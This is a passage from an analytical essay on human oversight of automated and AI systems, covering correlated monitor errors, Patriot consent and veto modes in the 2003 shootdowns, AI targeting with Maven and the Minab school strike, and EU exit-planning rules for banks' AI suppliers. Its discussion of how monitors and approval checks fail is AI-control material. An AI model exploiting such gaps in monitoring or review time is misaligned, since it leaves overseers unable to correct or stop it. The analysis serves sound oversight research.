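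It also fails if the agent gives some warning and the monitor can respond by taking away its powers. A monitor that notices odd behaviour at 8:01 can revoke the agent's market access so that it can't trade at 9:30. Knight's 97 e-mails were such a warning. Nagaraj and Lee's model excludes this possibility, which seems too strict for many real systems, though a single disastrous order may well come without warning.

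Many disasters also consist of a long series of acts. Knight could not take back most of its 4 million trades, but no single trade would have ruined it, and a monitor that cut the system off after one minute would have prevented most of the loss. The result applies best to a single act, such as one enormous payment to the wrong account.

Even with gradual drift, adding monitors may not help much if they all make the same mistakes. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, if the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the variance of the error by only 40%, and adding more can't bring the reduction above 50%. Five monitors that read the same activity log will all miss whatever the log leaves out.

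Human approval can provide the time that monitoring needs, but only if the system waits for the approver's answer before acting. If a payment goes out unless somebody objects within a second, the approver has the right to refuse it but not enough time to do so. A bank can hold most large payments for an hour at little cost, while the crew of an air-defence battery may have only seconds before a missile lands.

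## Air defence and targeting when there are seconds to refuse

Early on 23 March 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide and thought the jet was a missile. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In both cases, people had the authority to hold fire.

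### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the air defence crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, appeared on their display. The track was heading straight at them. Their system sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The track met all the computer's criteria for a missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

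The crew believed they might die if they held fire, but nothing would have happened, and the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Like Oregon's voters, they thought their fallback was much worse than it was.

Several earlier failures had left the crew with little reason to doubt the symbol. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the kinds Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power with no warning to the airmen. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace.

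The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Crews had practised recognising threats but not false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command had concluded that the crew followed procedures.

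False alarms matter more when real attacks are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, almost certainly all successfully, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system misidentified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks rather than skies full of friendly aircraft.

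The second shootdown happened after commanders had tried to make the system safer. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they wanted a second look before any launch, so they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

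Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, believes the officer only meant to prepare, and either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Central Command's summary, quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, describes staff who "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which sounds more like a decision to fire. In both accounts, they believed a missile was coming. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile.

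An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What silence means

Patriot has two modes, and an operator who does nothing gets opposite results in them.

| Mode | If the operator does nothing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
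| Consent (semi-automatic) | The system holds fire | A real missile gets through |
| Veto (automatic) | The system fires | It shoots down a friendly aircraft |

Running out of time has the same effect as refusing in consent mode, and as approving in veto mode. On 2 April, keeping the launchers on standby had in effect turned a veto system into a consent system. The order to make them ready turned it back into a veto system, apparently without the officer realising.

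Suppose 100 alarms arrive during an attack, 90 for missiles and ten for friendly aircraft, and the operator has time to judge only 60. If the false alarms are evenly spread, the other 40 are for 36 missiles and four aircraft. A system that fires only with the operator's consent lets all 36 missiles through, while one that fires unless the operator vetoes it shoots at the missiles and the four aircraft.

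Whether a battery should fire by default, with the crew able to veto, depends on how many alarms are real and how much harm each mistake does. If a missile that gets through kills ten people on average and a mistaken shot kills two, firing by default saves lives when more than one alarm in six is real. In 2003 Patriot crews fired at nine real ballistic missiles and one false one, so a veto system was defensible for ballistic missiles. The only supposed anti-radiation missile in these accounts was a friendly aircraft, the Tornado. A battery could sensibly have used different modes for the two threats, but Hawley says automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. Its designers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for fighting a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit.

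A veto also requires somebody to be alert at the right moment. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise reliably under those conditions, and argues that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask first. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it did no harm only because no more missiles came.

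### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Patriot crews were deciding about objects already in the air, but armies now also use AI to help choose what to attack. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, highlights possible targets and sends strike requests up the chain of command. Maven works by consent, meaning that a person has to approve a strike.

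*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject targets, but nobody has reported achieving this. At that rate, if all 20 people did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

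In 2024 a general said units could complete a digital "target pass" in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET. That time probably reflects how quickly the information moves, rather than how long anyone thinks about it.

The saving in staff makes Maven harder to refuse. If the 20 staff had to go back to the methods of 2003, and output depended only on headcount, they would do about 1% of the old cell's work.

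Dependence also seems to be spreading quickly. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, up from more than 20,000 in May 2025, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The U.S. Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes plans for an eight-hour operator course. That may be enough time to learn the controls, but Hawley's main lesson from Patriot is that people learn when to distrust a system through long practice with difficult cases, and he thought even Patriot crews got too little of it.

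### How long a reviewer has

If a system proposes 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, one reviewer working without breaks has 28.8 seconds for each.

| Arrangement | Time per proposal reviewed | Proposals approved or rejected unread |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads all 1,000 | 28.8 seconds | 0 |
| Ten reviewers share them | 4.8 minutes | 0 |
| One reviewer reads a random sample of 48 | 10 minutes | 952 |
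| The system proposes only 48 a day | 10 minutes | 0 |

Adding reviewers costs money, which reduces the saving that made the system attractive. Reviewing only a sample costs less, but it is better at measuring errors than stopping them. If 50 of the 1,000 proposals are bad, a random sample of 48 has a better than 90% chance of including at least one, but on average it includes only two or three. The other bad proposals go ahead unless finding one stops the whole batch. A sample drawn from the riskier proposals can catch more. If a quick check flags 100 proposals near homes or schools, and 40 of them are bad, a random 48 of those 100 would include about 19 bad proposals on average.

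A slower tempo gives the best review of each target, and commanders who believe they are in a race will like it least.

Reviews can be short even when the workload would allow longer ones. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

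If the officer's account is right, 50 targets at 20 seconds each would have taken him about 17 minutes. Over an eight-hour day he could have spent more than nine minutes on each. He may have had other duties, but it seems more likely that the people in charge had decided 20 seconds was enough.

### Iran in 2026

The US and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons.

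One thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer, because several people can review targets at once and planners can prepare a list before a war begins. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He added that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. He didn't say in either statement how long his officers spent on each target.

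On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault and that the strike was probably due to an error on the target list. By September the military had not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

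AI's part in the strike remains in dispute. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. The site had once been part of a military base, but later satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder reported that the military had missed a note identifying it as a school. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials also blamed staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline exaggerates, since AI was only one of the causes they gave. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

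These accounts may all be true. Maven could have recommended the school as a target because people had failed to update a database, and an officer could then have approved it after checking the same database. More time would have helped the officer only if he had used it to look at a recent photograph or an ordinary online map.

### When an opponent is fast

The usual argument for rapid approval is that an opponent won't wait, and in air defence this is plainly right. Suppose ten missiles will land in 60 seconds, each interceptor must launch at least 20 seconds before impact, and an operator needs 30 seconds to judge each track. She can approve only one shot in time, and a system that requires her consent will hold fire against the other nine. Hawley has doubts about automation, but he accepts that such an attack requires a nearly autonomous defence, and warns that operators who trust the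 system too little can also get people killed.

The argument is weaker for attacks. It matters who set the deadline and what an hour's delay would change. A mobile missile launcher may drive away, so waiting can mean losing the chance to hit it, but a building will still be there tomorrow. The school at Minab was a fixed site on a target list, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had to approve it within seconds.

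Attackers lose surprise once the first bombs fall, which is a good reason to strike many places at once on the first day of a war. But the United States and Israel chose the date, so they could have checked fixed targets in the weeks before it, when no opponent was hurrying them.

Software can also make operations faster than they need to be. CSET notes that American forces have for decades planned each day's air missions over 72 hours, and suggests that AI could shorten this. If it cut the work to 24 hours, commanders could use the other 48 to check targets or to plan more strikes. If they always chose more strikes, the person who has to approve them would get none of the saved time.

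A broader version of the argument is that the side that strikes more targets will win, even if no single strike is urgent. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces. This is evidence against assuming that a faster campaign must go better, though it doesn't prove that a slower one would have.

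Speed also increases the number of mistakes. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. At those rates, a system that examined 1,000 objects would get 600 right and 400 wrong, while analysts who examined 100 would get 84 right and 16 wrong. The system would make about seven times as many correct identifications but 25 times as many mistakes, which people would then have to catch. Today's software is probably better, but Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

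### Deciding before the engagement

If nobody has time to judge each action, people can set the rules beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents in general. The person in charge writes down rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent works within them, and afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. The paper presents this as an addition to human intervention during the work, not a replacement for it.

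A commander could set rules before a battle that let people refuse while they still have time to think. She could let an air-defence system fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require consent for everything else. She could forbid it to fire into an agreed corridor for returning aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended after 2003. For attacks, she could require a new photograph of any building whose file is more than a year old. Automatic pauses on stock exchanges serve the same purpose.

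Rules written in advance work only for cases that somebody foresaw. Patriot already had such rules for identifying threats, and the Tornado met their criteria. There was even a procedure for aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the failure. A rule against bombing schools would not have protected the one at Minab if the system's records still showed it as a military base.

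Baum and colleagues list four places where their approach can fail: specifying the rules, translating them for the agent, getting the agent to comply, and inspecting the results. The Patriot criteria were a failure of specification. The Army also failed at inspection, which is needed to find out why rules fail and improve them. Despite reports of close calls during the 1991 Gulf War and Hawley's 1992 warning about automatic mode, the Army went on to reduce its crews' training. Sources told Cohen (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*) that commanders held off for months on ordering a standard intelligence review after Minab.

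A stopping condition can cover some cases that nobody foresaw, because it is triggered by harm, whatever the cause. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that causes grave civilian harm. Such a rule would have come too late for the children at Minab, but it might have exposed other outdated entries on the list. An enemy who knew the rule could try to trigger a pause by placing weapons near civilians. They would gain less from doing so if the pause applied only to planned strikes on fixed sites and not to air defence.

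The US military has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Such checks could well help if they draw on a separate source, such as public maps, rather than the same old database.

### American policy and the UN talks

Probasco calls Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, the Pentagon's main policy for responsible military AI. Its 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not require a person to approve every shot. Anthropic's contractual limit on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon rejected in February 2026, was stricter. Air-defence units have long had a similar requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody ever clearly defined it and that officials thought having a person at the controls met it.

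The Pentagon has recently favoured faster adoption of AI. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memo on accelerating military AI, and in March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status.

International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Most wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and campaigners called the result watered down.

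The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a proposal, which leaves no new rules. Countries that already have the technology can accept that outcome far more easily than countries that fear the technology. Their refusal was therefore credible, and the majority accepted weaker wording.

The conference president said the talks should work out which weapons international law forbids and which it allows under regulation. An agreement limited to autonomous weapons might not cover Maven, because a person still approves each strike, even if they have 28.8 seconds to do it.

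## EU rules that make banks plan their exit from technology suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Its main purpose is to keep them running through cyber-attacks and computer failures, but it also requires them to prepare for losing a technology supplier and to be able to leave one.

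### What a bank has to prepare

The strictest duties cover "critical or important" functions, meaning work whose failure would seriously harm a firm's finances, its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its licence. Processing payments would presumably count. According to the act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a firm that relies on an outside technology service for such work needs an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or giving customers a worse service.

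The firm must identify an alternative and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. It must also test the plan and review it periodically. The exit strategy must cover a decline in service quality as well as the supplier's collapse. Covering decline is useful with AI-drafted plans, because an AI planner that slowly gets worse may never cause an emergency that makes managers look for a replacement.

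Before signing a contract for critical work, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same company for other critical work. It may still choose an irreplaceable supplier. It must also keep a register of all its technology contracts and report new ones to its supervisor every year.

The contract must let the firm get its data back in an accessible format. For critical work, it must also let the firm inspect the supplier, and it must require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. A European bank can therefore secure something like the Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude without threats, by writing it into the contract while the bank can still choose another supplier.

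Other rules deal with sudden failures. Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must practise switching to backup systems. Central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, must have a second site with its own staffing arrangements, far enough from the first not to be affected by the same event.

But DORA does not generally require a firm to keep people who can do the work without the technology. A bank could satisfy the exit rules by planning to replace one AI model with another, as the Pentagon did.

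### AI suppliers and the supervisor's last resort

DORA defines technology services broadly enough to include an AI model that a bank rents online, and a bank needs an exit plan for any such service that supports critical work. Nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said most current uses involve limited autonomy.

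Regulators can also supervise a supplier directly if they designate it as critical to the financial system. They consider how many important firms rely on it, including through other suppliers, and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future, but set no timetable. One of them, Marc Andries, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the list. A supplier can apply for designation, and might do so to reassure cautious banks.

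The regulator in charge of a designated supplier can inspect it, demand information and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the regulator can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. The maximum total is about half a percent of a year's turnover. There is no such fine for rejecting a recommendation. Inspections outside the EU need the supplier's consent. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

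As a last resort, supervisors can order banks to suspend a service or end the contract. They must first consider whether this would endanger the banks' operations, and they must give the banks time to carry out their exit plans. This power is therefore useful only if the plans work. If they would fail, ordering banks to stop using the service could do more damage than the fault in it, and a supplier that knows this can reject the recommendation fairly safely.

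An exit plan that would work for one bank may also fail if many banks use it at once. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), three providers supply 44% of the third-party AI models that UK financial firms use. If the largest failed, its customers might all turn to the second largest, which might not have enough computing power for them. The ECB recommends that firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, as Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports. But a bank can't easily find out how many others have arranged the same fallback.

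### Rights to switch and to stop

The EU's Data Act, which applies beyond finance, makes it easier to leave cloud services, which probably include many AI systems that customers rent online. Most of the Act has applied since September 2025. A supplier cannot demand more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching.

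The customer still has to pay for its own work, such as rewriting instructions for the new system and retraining staff. The $60,000 that the organisation in the earlier example would need to change planners was all its own spending, so a ban on switching charges would not lower it. The requirement to hand over data in a usable form might lower it somewhat.

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a "high-risk" system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and stop it safely. High-risk systems include those that assess whether a person should get a loan or a job. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the EU has delayed these rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission had proposed that they apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring, and by August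 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

An overseer who stops an AI system needs another way to do its work. Suppose a loan officer notices that a credit-scoring system is treating applicants unfairly and switches it off. If the bank still employs people who can assess loans, applicants wait a little longer. Otherwise, nobody gets a loan until the system is running again, and the officer's manager will probably want it back on soon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists the right to decide and the option to replace a system as separate things that people may keep when they delegate work to AI. The AI Act protects the right to decide, while DORA and the Data Act help with the option to replace a system.

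### Whether fallbacks work when people need them

Banks have good reason to prepare, because outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). It is harder to tell whether their preparations are good enough. In November 2026, Walker reported that the ECB's latest review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and given nearly three-quarters poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Those figures cover cyber-security and technology in general, so they don't show how many banks could leave a supplier.

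RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from Copla that most firms think a right to terminate and a notice period are enough until someone tests them on critical work. This is one company's view in the trade press, not a survey finding, but the mistake it describes is easy to make.

Hospitals have more experience than banks of using their fallbacks. In May 2021, Ireland's public health service switched off all its computer systems to contain a ransomware attack, and staff went back to pen and paper. The service stopped its systems within hours but took about four months to restore them fully. Hospitals still provided urgent care, but many other patients lost their appointments.

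McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) found in *Hacked to Pieces?* that American hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Patients already in hospital when an attack began were also more likely to die. So these hospitals could do most of their normal work without their usual systems, but less safely.

Staff may not follow a written procedure. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, examined 76 reports of safety problems that happened while electronic records were unavailable. In 35 of them, the hospital had no procedure for the outage or staff did not follow it. Staff carried out the procedure successfully in only 21. The reports leave out outages that staff handled without problems, but they suggest that regular practice would help.

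Airlines already require such practice. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and since 2019 airlines have had to train them in simulators to recover from a stall and to fly by hand at low speed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their handling of the controls was rusty but mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

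The work people hand over to an AI planner is mostly mental, so a drill in which hospital staff copy last month's rota onto paper would not cover the more fragile skill of working out a new one when three nurses are ill. A bank should likewise have its staff assess some real loans from scratch.

### What a fallback is worth

The earlier example of a well-meaning but unreliable planner, whose drafts are worth anything from 0 to 100, helps compare the benefits of a fallback with its cost. Raising the fallback from 20 to 60 improves the approver's average result by 16 per decision, from 52 to 68.

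Suppose a bank decides on 500 AI-drafted plans a year and each point is worth €100. The better fallback is then worth €800,000 a year. If the bank spends €600,000 on staff, €100,000 on drills and €300,000 on duplicate systems, the fallback costs €1 million, so the bank loses €200,000 by keeping it. The bank would break even at 625 plans a year.

Raising the fallback's quality from 20 to 40 adds 6 points per decision, and raising it from 40 to 60 adds another 10, because the approver uses a better fallback more often. A bank that cuts the quality of its fallback to save money may therefore lose more than it expects.

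The calculation changes if the supplier is trying to take advantage of the bank. If the supplier knows how good the bank's fallback is, it can offer plans that are only slightly better. The bank then gets about 20 with the poor fallback and 60 with the good one, a gain of 40 per decision, or €2 million a year. On those assumptions, the good fallback is clearly worth having, even though the bank might never need to use it.

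In this example, protection against outages is a small part of a backup's value. The better fallback adds 40 points per decision when the planner is down, but if that happens on five working days out of 250, the average gain rises only from 16 to about 16.5. Outages would matter much more in a hospital, where a bad day without a plan can kill someone.

### Why banks spend too little on their own

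The bank in the example would lose €200,000 a year by keeping its fallback. Suppose the fallback is also worth €400,000 a year to others, because customers could still make payments during an outage and other banks would still receive the money they were owed. The total benefit would then be €1.2 million, more than the €1 million cost, but the bank would still save money by closing the team down.

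When a bank prepares to leave a technology supplier, some of the benefit goes to the supplier's other customers. If one large bank can credibly leave, the supplier has more reason to keep its prices down and its AI-drafted plans good for everyone. Each bank would rather have another bank pay for that preparation. Supervisors benefit too, because they can order a faulty service to stop only if enough banks can manage without it.

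A bank may also expect the government to keep an essential supplier running. *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024) warns that widespread use of AI from a few suppliers could worsen "too-big-to-fail" problems.

A legal requirement helps with all of this and also protects careful banks from rivals that could otherwise undercut them by dropping their backups. But a supervisor may not know which backups are worth their cost. DORA partly addresses this by demanding less of smaller and simpler firms and applying the exit rules only to critical work.

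### A fallback that can do only part of the work

A bank could comply with a rule on exit plans and still be unable to refuse the plans an AI drafts for it. It might keep a few people who can do the work by hand and show in a test that their procedure works, even though they could handle only a tenth of the current workload. The hospitals that lost their computers show that this problem is real.

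But even a small team can be useful for refusing individual plans. Suppose the bank's staff produce plans worth 60 but can handle only some of the decisions, and the fallback for the rest is worth 20. The approver saves the staff for the decisions where the AI's draft is worst.

| Share of decisions the staff can handle | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| 10% | 56 |
| 20% | 60 |
| 40% | 66 |
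| 60% or more | 68 |

A team that can handle a tenth of the work provides a quarter of the full benefit, and one that can handle a fifth provides half. The approver would do slightly better with a good team for a fifth of her decisions than with a mediocre fallback, worth 40, for all of them. If a bank can't afford to duplicate everything, it should probably keep a few people who are very good at the work.

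A small team can cope only if bad plans arrive at a steady rate. If the supplier releases a faulty update and half the plans in a week are terrible, the team will be overwhelmed. The team also does little to make a threat to leave the supplier credible, because the bank would need to replace all the supplier's work on the same day. A supplier that knows how small the team is could raise its price without much fear of losing the bank.

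A fallback can also become too small without anyone losing skill. Suppose a team once handled all of a bank's 500 plans a year, and AI makes planning so cheap that the bank now uses 5,000. The same team could handle only a tenth of the plans, yet its members would still pass their annual test. Oregon's safety net for schools lost value in a similar way, because the levy stayed the same while costs rose.

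In a better test, the bank would give the team a normal day's workload and record how much the team finishes, how good the results are and what has to wait. The bank could then decide in advance which work to drop. Many of the 5,000 plans may exist only because AI made them easy to produce, and the bank might manage for a month with the 500 that matter most.
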